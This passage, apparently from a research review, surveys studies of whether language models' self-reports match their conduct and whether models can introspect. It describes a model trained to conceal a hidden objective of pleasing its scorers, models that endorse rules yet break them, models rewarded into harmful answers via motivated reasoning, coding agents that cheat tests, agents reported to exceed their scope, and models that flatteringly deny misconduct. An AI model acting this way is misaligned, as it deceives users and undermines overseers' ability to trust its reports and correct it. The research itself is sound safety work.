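This may be less common with ordinary traits, because the traits most likely to go unreported are those that fit no familiar concept. Honesty and risk-taking have names, and pretraining text describes many people who have them, but it doesn't describe a shopper who gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and quiet a weight of −40. The lottery model, with only 9 billion parameters, described itself correctly, presumably because it already had the concept it needed.

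The experiments also can't show that a model could be honest without representing itself as honest. When the model shops for Macbeth, it doesn't need to represent itself as loving high ceilings, so the absence of that self-representation is weak evidence. A closer experiment would leave out the characters and give the model random preferences about its own conduct, such as how much to value brevity, humour, detail, formality and caution in its answers. The experimenter could then ask the model how much weight it gives each of these qualities and how much a stranger gives them, and repeat the tests on layers.

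### An objective that a model conceals

Unlike the model at checkpoint 1000, some models have a reason to hide something. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and a different group of colleagues built a model to test whether auditors could uncover a secret aim. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model learned that the systems scoring its answers have certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and learned to satisfy those biases while concealing this objective from users. For example, it tends to add chocolate when asked for a banana bread recipe.

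This model could give an auditor an innocent answer about its aims and still represent the objective internally. The Anthropic researchers looked at the words its activations favoured at the start of its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 on recipe requests, on questions about the model itself, and even on neutral requests such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective.

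This shows that the relevant concepts are active and that they appear alongside words like "assistant" and "AI". It doesn't quite show that the model represents itself as trying to please its scorers, because a list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related. The logit lens, an older method for reading activations, found neither word in the same places, so even a search inside the network can miss a representation that is there.

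### Conduct that bypasses what a model can say

The newer method, the Jacobian lens, makes it possible to ask whether conduct depends on representations that a model could put into words. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one token alters the network's final activations at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers J. If h is the activations and W is the table that normally turns final activations into scores for possible tokens, then, leaving out some rescaling, the lens computes

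scores = WJh

A high score for "Spanish" means the activations contain something that would, on average, make the model more likely to say "Spanish" now or later. The researchers call such representations verbalizable. They can also swap one for another, for example replacing "Spanish" with an equally strong "French".

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given passages in Spanish and other languages without being told the language. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the model's internal representations, the model called a Spanish passage French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was among the top words in those representations in all these tasks, but writing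 in Spanish didn't depend on it. The paper compares this to the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar. Similarly, Chomsky described native speakers as following rules that they can't state.

The researchers made this swap only in the part of the prompt that set the task, so the model could still have picked up the language from the passage. A test with line lengths avoids that problem. The model read text broken into lines of similar length and continued it, starting new lines at about the right place. This requires tracking the number of characters in a line, yet no numbers appeared among the top words. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties, at every position in the text, didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from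 46 to 65.

So the model can use a count without holding it in a form it could put into words, and can produce that form when someone asks. An experimenter can then change the reported number without changing the model's behavior, just as a fault in a thermostat's display doesn't affect the heating. The reporting account looks right for this skill.

A trait like honesty may work differently, because breaking a line is a routine skill that the model has practised on huge amounts of text. In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work to ask. Its summaries of its work then became more honest even without interruptions, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the verbalizable representations of 176 words related to ethics and reflection, such as "ethical" and "truth", raised the score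 to 0.22.

Most of that improvement therefore depended on something the model could say. But words like "truth" needn't attribute honesty to the model, so a general concern with honesty might be enough to produce the improvement. Some of the training reflections discussed the model's own actions, and training another copy on reflections about a different assistant's work would help show whether that mattered.

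## Stating a value without acting on it

A model can know a value in detail, recommend it in conversation and still choose against it. Baines and colleagues produced such a model by adding a few profit-seeking examples to the training of their charter-following dispatcher. In their task, anyone can calculate which choice the charter requires and which makes the most money.

### A charter that ignores prices

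The dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run if its skill rating is at least the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. The dispatcher breaks ties by time since each crew's last run, then by number of deferrals that quarter, then by registry rank. The charter never mentions price, but a dispatcher who wants profit picks the cheapest crew.

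In one training example, a run with a difficulty of 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest charges 40 coins to set out, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty, so its total is 40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65 = 405. The next cheapest crew costs 510. Kest is also the only crew with a skill rating of at least 4, so both motives lead to the same choice. The assistant answers with one line naming the crew. In the main tests, the two motives lead to different choices, and following the charter costs about 1.5 times as much as hiring the cheapest crew on average.

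The table gives the percentage of test choices in which GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, followed the charter after midtraining on 190 million tokens.

| Midtraining documents | Before any examples | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 33 | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Unrelated | 16 | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| About profit | 19 | 5 | 0 | 38 |

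The first column is hard to interpret because many of its answers were unreadable. The other columns show that both motives were fragile. The profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous examples, but only 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

The same 164 profit-seeking examples reduced charter-following from 37% to 5% in the model that read unrelated documents. The charter documents therefore raised charter-following by 53 percentage points with ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points with the mixed ones. Using about five times as many charter documents raised charter-following after the mixed examples only from 13% to 17%. Most of these figures come from a single training run each, but the large drop also appeared in two smaller models.

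### What the dispatcher still says

Baines and colleagues questioned the two charter models, one trained with the profit-seeking examples and one without. They gave each model a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. They also asked how it would pick a crew, or how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether it brought up the charter's rules. Finally, they made each model choose between following a rule and making a profit. In one question, a fairness policy required giving the next order to a supplier that had already had two orders cancelled, but another supplier was cheaper. The two models scored nearly the same on every set of questions.

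Most of these questions test knowledge more than commitment. A law student, for example, can recite a statute she doesn't intend to obey. The supplier questions come closer to testing a value, though the model isn't the one who gives the order.

If one internal state had produced both the choices and the endorsement, training that reversed the choices should have weakened the endorsement too. It didn't, so the result supports the separate-learning account for this model. It is weaker evidence against the driving account, because in the toy model, B = T + cD + e′, the behaviour B can fall while the self-description D stays the same, as long as T falls. Endorsing the charter wasn't enough to make the model follow it, but it may still have had a small effect. The remaining 8 points give a rough idea of how small, since they include everything the documents still contributed.

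The result also fits awkwardly with the persona selection model, which treats training examples as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documents make a charter-following Assistant 99 times as likely as a profit-seeking one. Suppose also that when the motives conflict, a charter-follower picks the cheapest crew 5% of the time by mistake, and a profit-seeker picks it 95% of the time. Each training example of that choice then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is profit-seeking by 19. Two examples multiply them by 361, which is enough to outweigh the documents.

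The theory easily explains why 164 examples changed the choices, but an Assistant that had become a profit-seeker should also have started to talk like one. The chat results fit only if the model adopted a character who praises the charter but still books the cheapest crew, or learned a habit that applies only when it fills in a dispatch line.

### Rules that no example used

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model follows rules that it has only read about. They used examples in which the charter and profit conflict and the assistant always follows the charter. Five of the seven rules determined the assistant's choices in these examples. The other two, the weekly limit and the rule about deferrals, never did, though the midtraining documents covered both.

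Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without the charter documents. In cases that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised charter-following from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. Still, a model committed to the charter as a whole should have followed all seven rules about equally often.

The result was worse for an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and there is a third truth value, Perhaps. Models read documents about eight such rules and then trained on examples that used four of them. They followed the other four less often after this training than before it.

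Even the documents' modest effect on conduct came partly from worked cases. About half of the charter documents contained them, such as a memo that lists four crews' records and explains which one should get the run. The rest discussed the rules in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked cases with more general discussion in Gemma-3-12B's midtraining, charter-following after ambiguous examples fell from 65% to 37%. Without any charter documents, it was 22%, so the worked cases accounted for about two-thirds of the documents' effect.

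Other studies of midtraining may have the same ambiguity. A document that describes an assistant as fair will often include a story in which the assistant treats someone fairly, and the model may learn more from the story than from the description.

### Reasoning that quotes the charter

The dispatchers so far answered immediately, with no chance to recall the charter first. Baines and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments with a version of Gemma 4 that can write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, models with and without the charter documents differed by only 8 points, and both mostly chose profit. With reasoning, the charter model had a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning.

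The model's reasoning often used the charter to narrow down the crews and sometimes quoted phrases from the midtraining documents, but it then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Ignoring the rules would be much stronger evidence than forgetting them of a gap between stating a value and acting on it, because a model that has forgotten half a procedure may still be trying to follow it. Reminders given to Gemma-3-27B models suggest that access to the details matters. Telling these models to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter by name, made little difference. Charter-following clearly increased only when the prompt listed the charter's rules. But that prompt was also an instruction, which a model might obey without any prior commitment to the charter.

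### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

A few contrary examples can weaken a value by accident. A harder test is to train the value into a model by several methods and then reward the model for violating it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran this test on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses, and favour America. The "bare" constitution gives no reasons. The "assigned" one says the rules bind the model because its constitution assigns them. The "value-grounded" one derives the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, it says the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems.

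Each model was trained on documents about its constitution, then on answers that followed the constitution, and then by reinforcement learning with a judge that scored new answers against the constitution. Afterwards, the models almost always chose a listed cheese over an unlisted one and an American company over a foreign one. When the models were asked why, the assigned-rules model's answers cited its constitution, and the value-grounded model's answers described benefits to America.

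The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that another model had rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalized them for answering the same requests written in plain words. Before this training, the character-trained models gave seriously harmful answers to at most 1.4% of new requests in mathematical form, compared with 8% for the original gpt-oss-20b. Halfway through, the figures were 60% and 82%. By the end, they were 85% to 91% for the character-trained models, depending on the constitution and the starting point, and 92% for the original model.

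Character training slowed the change, but a control suggests the rule about harm wasn't responsible. Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on the bare constitution with that rule removed. It gave harmful answers to less than 1% of the rewritten requests at first and to 59% at the halfway point, much like the models that had the rule. So a model whose constitution never mentioned harm still acted in line with the rule at first, and showed some resistance to losing that behavior.

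The reason given for the rules made little difference either, as the three kinds of model ended up about equally harmful. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that explaining rules makes models less likely to reinterpret them. But Li and colleagues didn't reward their models for breaking the rules, and a direct reward may overwhelm the effect of explaining them. Loyalty to America is also an unusual reason to avoid harm, and each constitution went through character training only once, so better reasons might still help.

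### Arguing that a rule does not apply

In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that their rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. One dismissed a shiv as "just a small weapon", and another reasoned that using stolen credit cards wasn't violent. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning toward a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach.

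The judges in this training saw only the final answers, so nothing directly rewarded these arguments. A plausible explanation is that character training had taught the models to consult their constitution before answering. They kept doing that after the reward changed their answers, so they had to reason from a rule against harm to a harmful answer.

This makes it hard to say whether the models' stated commitment changed along with their behavior. Khursheed and colleagues don't report asking the models afterwards whether they still accepted the rule about harm. The models' reasoning suggests that they did, since a model that had dropped the rule wouldn't need to find an exception to it. They also still refused nearly all the plainly worded requests. In effect, the models had narrowed the rule, much as Ron believed that killing was wrong only when the victim was one of his own people. An auditor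 who asked "Do you avoid causing harm?" might therefore get a sincere yes.

The stated preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, while the stated preference for America often weakened, even after further training that didn't reward any rule-breaking. A developer who saw a model's stated patriotism decline therefore couldn't conclude that its conduct had got worse in other ways.

Khursheed and colleagues also trained models in programming environments where cheating was possible but would break the rule against gaming evaluations. They tested the models on problems that only a cheating answer could pass, and told them to stop and report contradictory tests. In one of these tests, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% after this training. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, though their rates varied a lot between training runs.

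In a further version, about a quarter of the training text came from questions about the constitution, including questions about gaming a metric, and a judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. This didn't reduce cheating in the programming tests. During the same training run, the model was learning to support the rule in conversation and break it in programming tasks, and each reward mainly affected the setting where the model received it. The character training did carry over to short, mostly written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it expressed gratitude. On these, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original.

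Khursheed and colleagues suggest that reward for bad conduct may have contributed to recent incidents outside such experiments. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers, they noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. Nobody has shown that opposing rewards caused either incident, but in both, the model mentioned a limit in its reasoning and then went past it.

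### Reminders within a conversation

A model's self-description might affect its behavior more if the model produces it just before acting, because a statement already in the conversation can influence a later choice even if training didn't link the two.

Khursheed and colleagues tested something close to this on a model halfway through its training on harmful requests. They started the model's reasoning with a sentence in which it decides to check the request against its constitution or, for comparison, one in which it decides to restate the problem, and let it continue. The outcomes differed in 677 of 3,458 pairs of answers. In 524 of those, the model refused after the constitution opening and answered after the other one. If the remaining 153 went the other way, the constitution opening prevented harmful answers in about 11% of cases on net.

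This is good evidence that a model's reference to its own rules can change what it does next. The comparison opening shows that an arbitrary interruption would not have worked as well. But the effect was much smaller than the reward's, and most of the harmful answers remained. Putting the whole constitution in the prompt helped in all 12 trained models tested, but it didn't restore the original refusals either.

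The experiment can't show whether the sentence worked because it described the model. "My constitution" refers to the model, but the sentence may have helped because it was a reminder to think about harm. Testing an opening in which the model checks the request against another company's constitution would help distinguish these explanations.

Because of this kind of influence, a self-report that matches a later choice in the same conversation may not reflect a lasting trait, as Kocielnik and colleagues pointed out.

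### Personality questionnaires

Many researchers have given language models the questionnaires that psychologists often use to measure people's traits. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared 12 chat models' answers with their behaviour. They used a standard questionnaire for the Big Five traits and another for self-regulation, and ran each item 27 times per model with different prompts and settings.

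The researchers measured behaviour with tasks adapted from research on people. For risk-taking, they counted how many of 32 cards a model would turn over in a game where some cards carried penalties. For honesty, they compared a model's confidence with its accuracy. For sycophancy, they had a model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion and checked whether it changed its answer. They measured social bias through word associations.

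Only about 24% of the relationships between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its relationships in the predicted direction.

These numbers may understate how well the questionnaires can predict behaviour. Han and colleagues looked for relationships between scores and behaviour within each model, where scores differed because of the prompt, the settings and randomness. If a model's trait hardly changes between runs, there is little variation in the trait to correlate with its behaviour.

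Their other test is closer to an intervention. A prompt told the models to be agreeable, and their self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, with a regression coefficient of 3.95. The effect on sycophancy was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the expectation that sycophancy would also rise is based on people, and an agreeable assistant could be warm to a user without adopting the user's view of a moral dilemma. Kocielnik and colleagues' later steering experiment is stronger in this respect, because it compared self-reported risk-taking with actual gambling.

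### A questionnaire made for language models

One reply to such results is that the Big Five describe how people differ, and language models differ in other ways. A model may have no stable level of extraversion but add disclaimers very consistently. Contreras (2026) tested this reply in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about assistant behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing too readily. Each of the 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

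The answers fell into five groups: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution about ambiguous requests), boldness (originality and confidence), and verbosity (adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help). The models described themselves very consistently on all five.

Contreras measured behaviour by giving each of the 25 models 20 ordinary prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 answers. Three language models judged all the answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the models.

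| Trait | Self-reports and people's ratings | People's ratings and model judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, so their ratings could be used to check the models' self-reports. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. Its ratings were reliable enough that an accurate self-report could have correlated with them at up to about 0.78, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it as far more guarded.

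Verbosity was a partial exception, though with only 25 models its true correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose didn't write noticeably more words, so their self-reports may have reflected a habit of adding unrequested material more than the length of their responses.

Contreras suggests that later training teaches models to present themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. That would explain how a model can give the same answers 30 times and still describe its behaviour wrongly. The study found that models that call themselves cautious are generally no more cautious than others. But because it only compares models with one another, it can't show whether changing one model's self-description would change its behaviour.

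### Which explanations survive

The idea that human questionnaires measure the wrong thing now explains much less of the gap between models' answers and their behaviour. Contreras's items described what assistants do, and the gap remained. The idea also can't explain the dispatcher, which answered questions about the rules it was breaking. But the form of a question still matters. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of statements, the two formats ranked the models in almost unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Precise questions about a particular situation might predict behaviour better than statements that begin "I tend to".

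A model might also hold the value it states but act on a stronger one. Baines and colleagues' price test seems to fit this. They varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest crew. The model trained only on ambiguous examples followed the charter at about the same rate whatever the price. The one trained with 2% profit-seeking examples followed it less often as the price rose, as we would expect from a dispatcher who cares a little about the charter and more about money.

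But a dispatcher that chose only on price could produce the same pattern through errors, because it has to add up several charges for each crew and will confuse two totals more often when they are close. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would compare the dispatcher's price curve with that of a model trained on the same examples but on no text about the charter.

A competing motive can't easily explain why those models often failed to apply the two undemonstrated rules, the weekly limit and the rule about deferrals. Their training examples always put the charter ahead of profit, and the models paid the higher price whenever one of the five demonstrated rules required it, so they had evidently learned to give up profit. The simplest explanation is that they had learned the five comparisons in the examples and had only partly learned to follow the charter itself.

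The remaining possibility is that the model holds the value weakly. None of the experiments excludes this, and it fits how easily a few examples or a direct reward changed the models' conduct. It fits less well with the dispatcher's unchanged endorsement, because a single weak value should have weakened in conversation too. The chat questions may have been too easy to detect a decline, since someone who cares a little about fairness and someone who cares a lot would both give the order to the supplier who is owed it when the difference in price is small. An experimenter could test this by increasing that difference step by step, as in the dispatch task, and checking whether the model's stated answer changes at the same point as its choice of crew.

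## Whether a model's description of itself is about that model

The 25 models that Contreras tested described themselves consistently but often wrongly. Perhaps they were describing what is typical of models like them rather than themselves. A new employee who is asked how quickly he answers emails might likewise say "within a day" because that is normal in offices. His answer may be true, but any of his colleagues could have given the same answer for the same reason.

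Models are trained on a lot of text about AI assistants, so they could answer questions about their own honesty or caution from general knowledge about assistants. Such an answer wouldn't show whether a model represents itself as honest or cautious, since the model might have such a representation and not use it when answering.

A self-report can count as evidence either way only if it contains something specific to the model that gives it. The strongest source of such content would be privileged access, meaning access to information about the model's own states that an outside observer with the same text would lack.

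### How people come to know themselves

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour with shared theories about what usually causes what, though they assume they have privileged access to their reasons. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. In several experiments, outsiders who only read about the situation named much the same causes as the people who had been in it.

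Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains how someone could describe herself correctly without looking inward. Bem argued that when a person's internal cues are weak, she infers her attitudes from her own behaviour, much as an observer would. She might notice that she always books a window seat and conclude that she likes the view.

A language model is in a worse position than Bem's traveller because it normally has no record of its earlier conversations. If it also lacks privileged access, it can describe itself only from the shared theory.

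### The same question about "you" and about AI agents

*Strangers to Themselves* makes a comparison like Nisbett and Wilson's, but with language models. The researchers used nine tests of behaviour, including giving in to a user's pressure, treating applicants differently by race or sex, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's booking rules. They tested twelve entries: six small or medium-sized models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three run both with and without written reasoning.

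Each test measures behaviour under several conditions. In the sycophancy test, a model answers multiple-choice questions in different academic subjects, and a user then insists that another option is right. The model's rate for a subject is how often it abandons a correct answer. Each model also predicts its own rate for every subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this, predicting that it would never give in.

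The table gives the average correlations over all the tests and models.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its results under other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, after seeing the same results | 0.28 |
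| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the exact items (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The 0.35 is not directly comparable, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, which took one model's answers at a time, answers given after seeing the exact items correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

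The frontier models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', although the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

### How much there was to know

A low correlation can also come from noisy measurements. A model that gives in 30% of the time will often give in 20% or 40% of the time in a sample of 20 questions, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't match the measured rates exactly. The researchers estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation expected from a perfect predictor, by taking the square root of the rates' estimated reliability. Reliability is the correlation between two repeated sets of measurements. If it is 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8. They excluded cases with a reliability below 0.5. Self-predictions made with the exact items reached a median of 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of the failure.

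Another possibility is that the models behave too similarly for self-knowledge to be of much use. Let r be the correlation between one model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and let c be its noise ceiling. The share of the measurable variation that is specific to the model is then about

1 − (r/c)²

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 44%. The share was only about 4% for knowledge of academic subjects, because models find the same subjects hard, so a generic answer is nearly as good as any answer could be. It was as high as 97% for breaking the airline's rules. Self-knowledge should help most on that test, but the test had only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of a long interaction before predicting how it would end.

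The discrimination test is more informative because it had 33 conditions, the models could see each question in full, and about three-quarters of the variation was specific to the model. Predictions about "you" and predictions about AI agents in general both scored 0.26.

The answers may still contain a little self-knowledge. When models were shown the exact test items, their self-predictions correlated with their actual behaviour even after accounting for how other models behaved, at 0.15 on the discrimination test and 0.21 on the sycophancy test. But the models could have predicted this much by reading the items well, without any access to their own tendencies.

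### The flattering answer

The word "you" changed the size of the predictions. On the six tests where a high rate is bad, models' estimates for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were given the exact test items. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher than other agents.

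Models also seem to answer the two questions in different ways. Asked what they would do themselves, they tend to state a policy, such as "I would not", and answer exactly zero, whereas they are more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents. In a follow-up with six models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents. Describing the misconduct more explicitly made the denials stronger. One Gemini model estimated that it would game a graded exam 75% of the time, but 0% once the question explained that this meant choosing wrong answers for points.

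A model would give answers like these if it represented itself as better behaved than most AI systems, but also if it had learned in training to deny misconduct whenever a question contains the word "you". The bias is therefore weak evidence that the model attributes better behavior to itself, and if it does, the attribution is often false.

### Training a model on its own record

A developer could try to give a model the record it lacks of its own behaviour. The researchers measured how often four open models said yes to various families of questions, then trained each model to state its own rates. The models' predictions improved, but the training also changed their behaviour. Suppose a model says yes to 60 questions in 100, and training it to say "60" happens to reduce its real rate to 45. Its answer then describes the model as it was before the training, and retraining it to say "45"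 might change its behaviour again.

The improvement was also narrow. The trained models predicted themselves better on the discrimination test, but training had also made three of the four more typical, so other models' average behaviour predicted those three better too.

The researchers also trained models to predict details of a single response, such as its second word, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Its predictions of its general tendencies hardly improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. A model can evidently learn to predict what it will say next without learning how it tends to behave. Most of the evidence for introspection concerns predictions of single responses.

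### Evidence for privileged access

Felix Binder and colleagues introduced this training on single responses in 2024. They found that a model trained to predict its own responses predicted them better than a different model trained on the same data. Since the training data was the same, the advantage had to come from something in the first model.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this could be privileged access, but point out that the model may be simulating its own response. Someone can predict whether she will laugh at a joke by telling it to herself. She uses her own sense of humour, which nobody else has, but doesn't need any opinion about what it is like.

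Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage in models without special training for it. In three tasks from their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, a model predicts a particular word of its next answer, predicts which side it will take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, and works out which of five similar questions led to a given answer. In a fourth task, the model writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

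The benchmark has no questions about AI systems in general, which were the most important control in *Strangers to Themselves*. The results on dilemmas also have another explanation. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer than its immediate answers to the choices it made after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues found that asking a smaller model for a forecast spread its attention more evenly over the text, and they suggest that this makes it analyze the dilemma more carefully. If so, GPT-5.2 may have predicted its considered choice by thinking about the dilemma, without examining itself.

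They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. It could then answer "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training. However, they limited its answers to the 50 words used in training, so the model might have answered correctly just from a habit of producing a certain word after a certain question.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, October 2025) tests a model's access to its own activations more directly, using a method called concept injection. The experimenter tells the model that a researcher can put "thoughts" into its mind. In some trials, the experimenter then adds a steering vector for a concept to the model's activations, and in others does nothing. Some Claude models detected a fair number of the injections and rarely reported one that hadn't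 happened. The prompt was the same in both kinds of trial, so someone who read only the prompt would have had to guess whether there had been an injection.

### What an outsider could have worked out

Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter standard for introspection, which requires a model's report to be more reliable than any a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less. If a simple program that reads only the prompt can make the same report, the model's success doesn't show that it used information about its own states.

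Singh and colleagues applied a similar test to two earlier experiments. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues gave a Llama model short sentences about ordinary actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They sorted the sentences into two groups by the activations each produced in the model, showed the model some of the sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which seemed to show that it could observe its own activations.

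But the groups also differed in ways visible in the text, such as whether the action was wrong. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before the network processes it. These classifiers predicted one set of labels about as well as the model did. The researchers based another set on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences. These labels still described the model's own activations, but the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

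The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, gave a model false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The model then had to predict how strongly its activations favoured each answer, choosing from three categories of strength. For the correct answer, a classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" predicted a Llama model's category 50% of the time, while the model's own prediction was correct 46% of the time. For a Gemma model, the classifier was correct 57% of the time and the model 48%. Well-known names probably produce stronger beliefs, so an outsider could make a good guess from the names alone.

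### Tampering and strange prompts

Concept injection avoids this problem because the prompt contains no trace of the vector. Singh and colleagues object that a model could notice something unusual without noticing that someone had changed its activations. They added trials in which they left the activations normal but gave the model a strange prompt, telling it that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

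Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result when the only choices were "injection" and "nothing". But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. With "the prompt was manipulated" as a third choice, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama mostly chose "injection", and Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

These models seem to detect oddness in general, whatever the cause. Singh and colleagues leave open whether the models can introspect, since a system could observe its own state correctly without knowing what caused it. They also argue that better detection wouldn't settle whether the models introspect. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be highly accurate without representing its own states.

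*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) answers part of this objection with a harder task. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or at none, and asked the model to identify the place. Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right word 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They couldn't have done this from a general sense that something was wrong. The models failed to locate random vectors of the same size, so they weren't responding to size alone. However, the researchers had kept only the concepts that the models located best.

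The researchers also traced how the models produce this answer. One group of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, affects whether the model reports a change at all. In a later layer, one or two heads help select where it reports the change. When the researchers made those heads attend to a different word, the models most often named that word instead. So the report depends on an internal change in a specific way. Zou and colleagues count this as introspective access, whereas Singh and colleagues would also want evidence that the model represents the state as its own. The second standard matters more for the question about traits, because a model can locate a disturbance at the sixth word without attributing a state to itself.

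### Causal bypass

A report can be faithful without being grounded, like the sticker on the thermostat. A display that calculated the setting from the date would have the same fault, although it would nearly always be correct if the owner turned the heating up every winter. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this causal bypass, meaning that the report relies on signals that are correlated with its subject but have no causal connection to it.

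Researchers studied models' reports about very small parts of a network, where the truth is easy to measure. They trained models to read a passage and report, for example, how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. On new passages, the reports correlated strongly with the real values. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was reading, the reports no longer tracked the value in most cases. For neurons in late layers, the reports were no better than chance unless the word was at the very end of the passage. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other information about the passage.

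The remedy was to make such replacements during training and require the model to report the new value. Training minimised

L = w × L(natural) + (1 − w) × L(replaced) + β × L(drift)

where the first two terms measure errors in reporting natural and replaced values, the third measures how far the model's ordinary behaviour has changed, and w and β set their relative importance. This removed most of the bypass while keeping reports of natural values accurate. The advantage was greatest on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, where the correlations that a bypass relies on are more likely to fail. But the skill didn't extend to neurons or layers that the training had left out.

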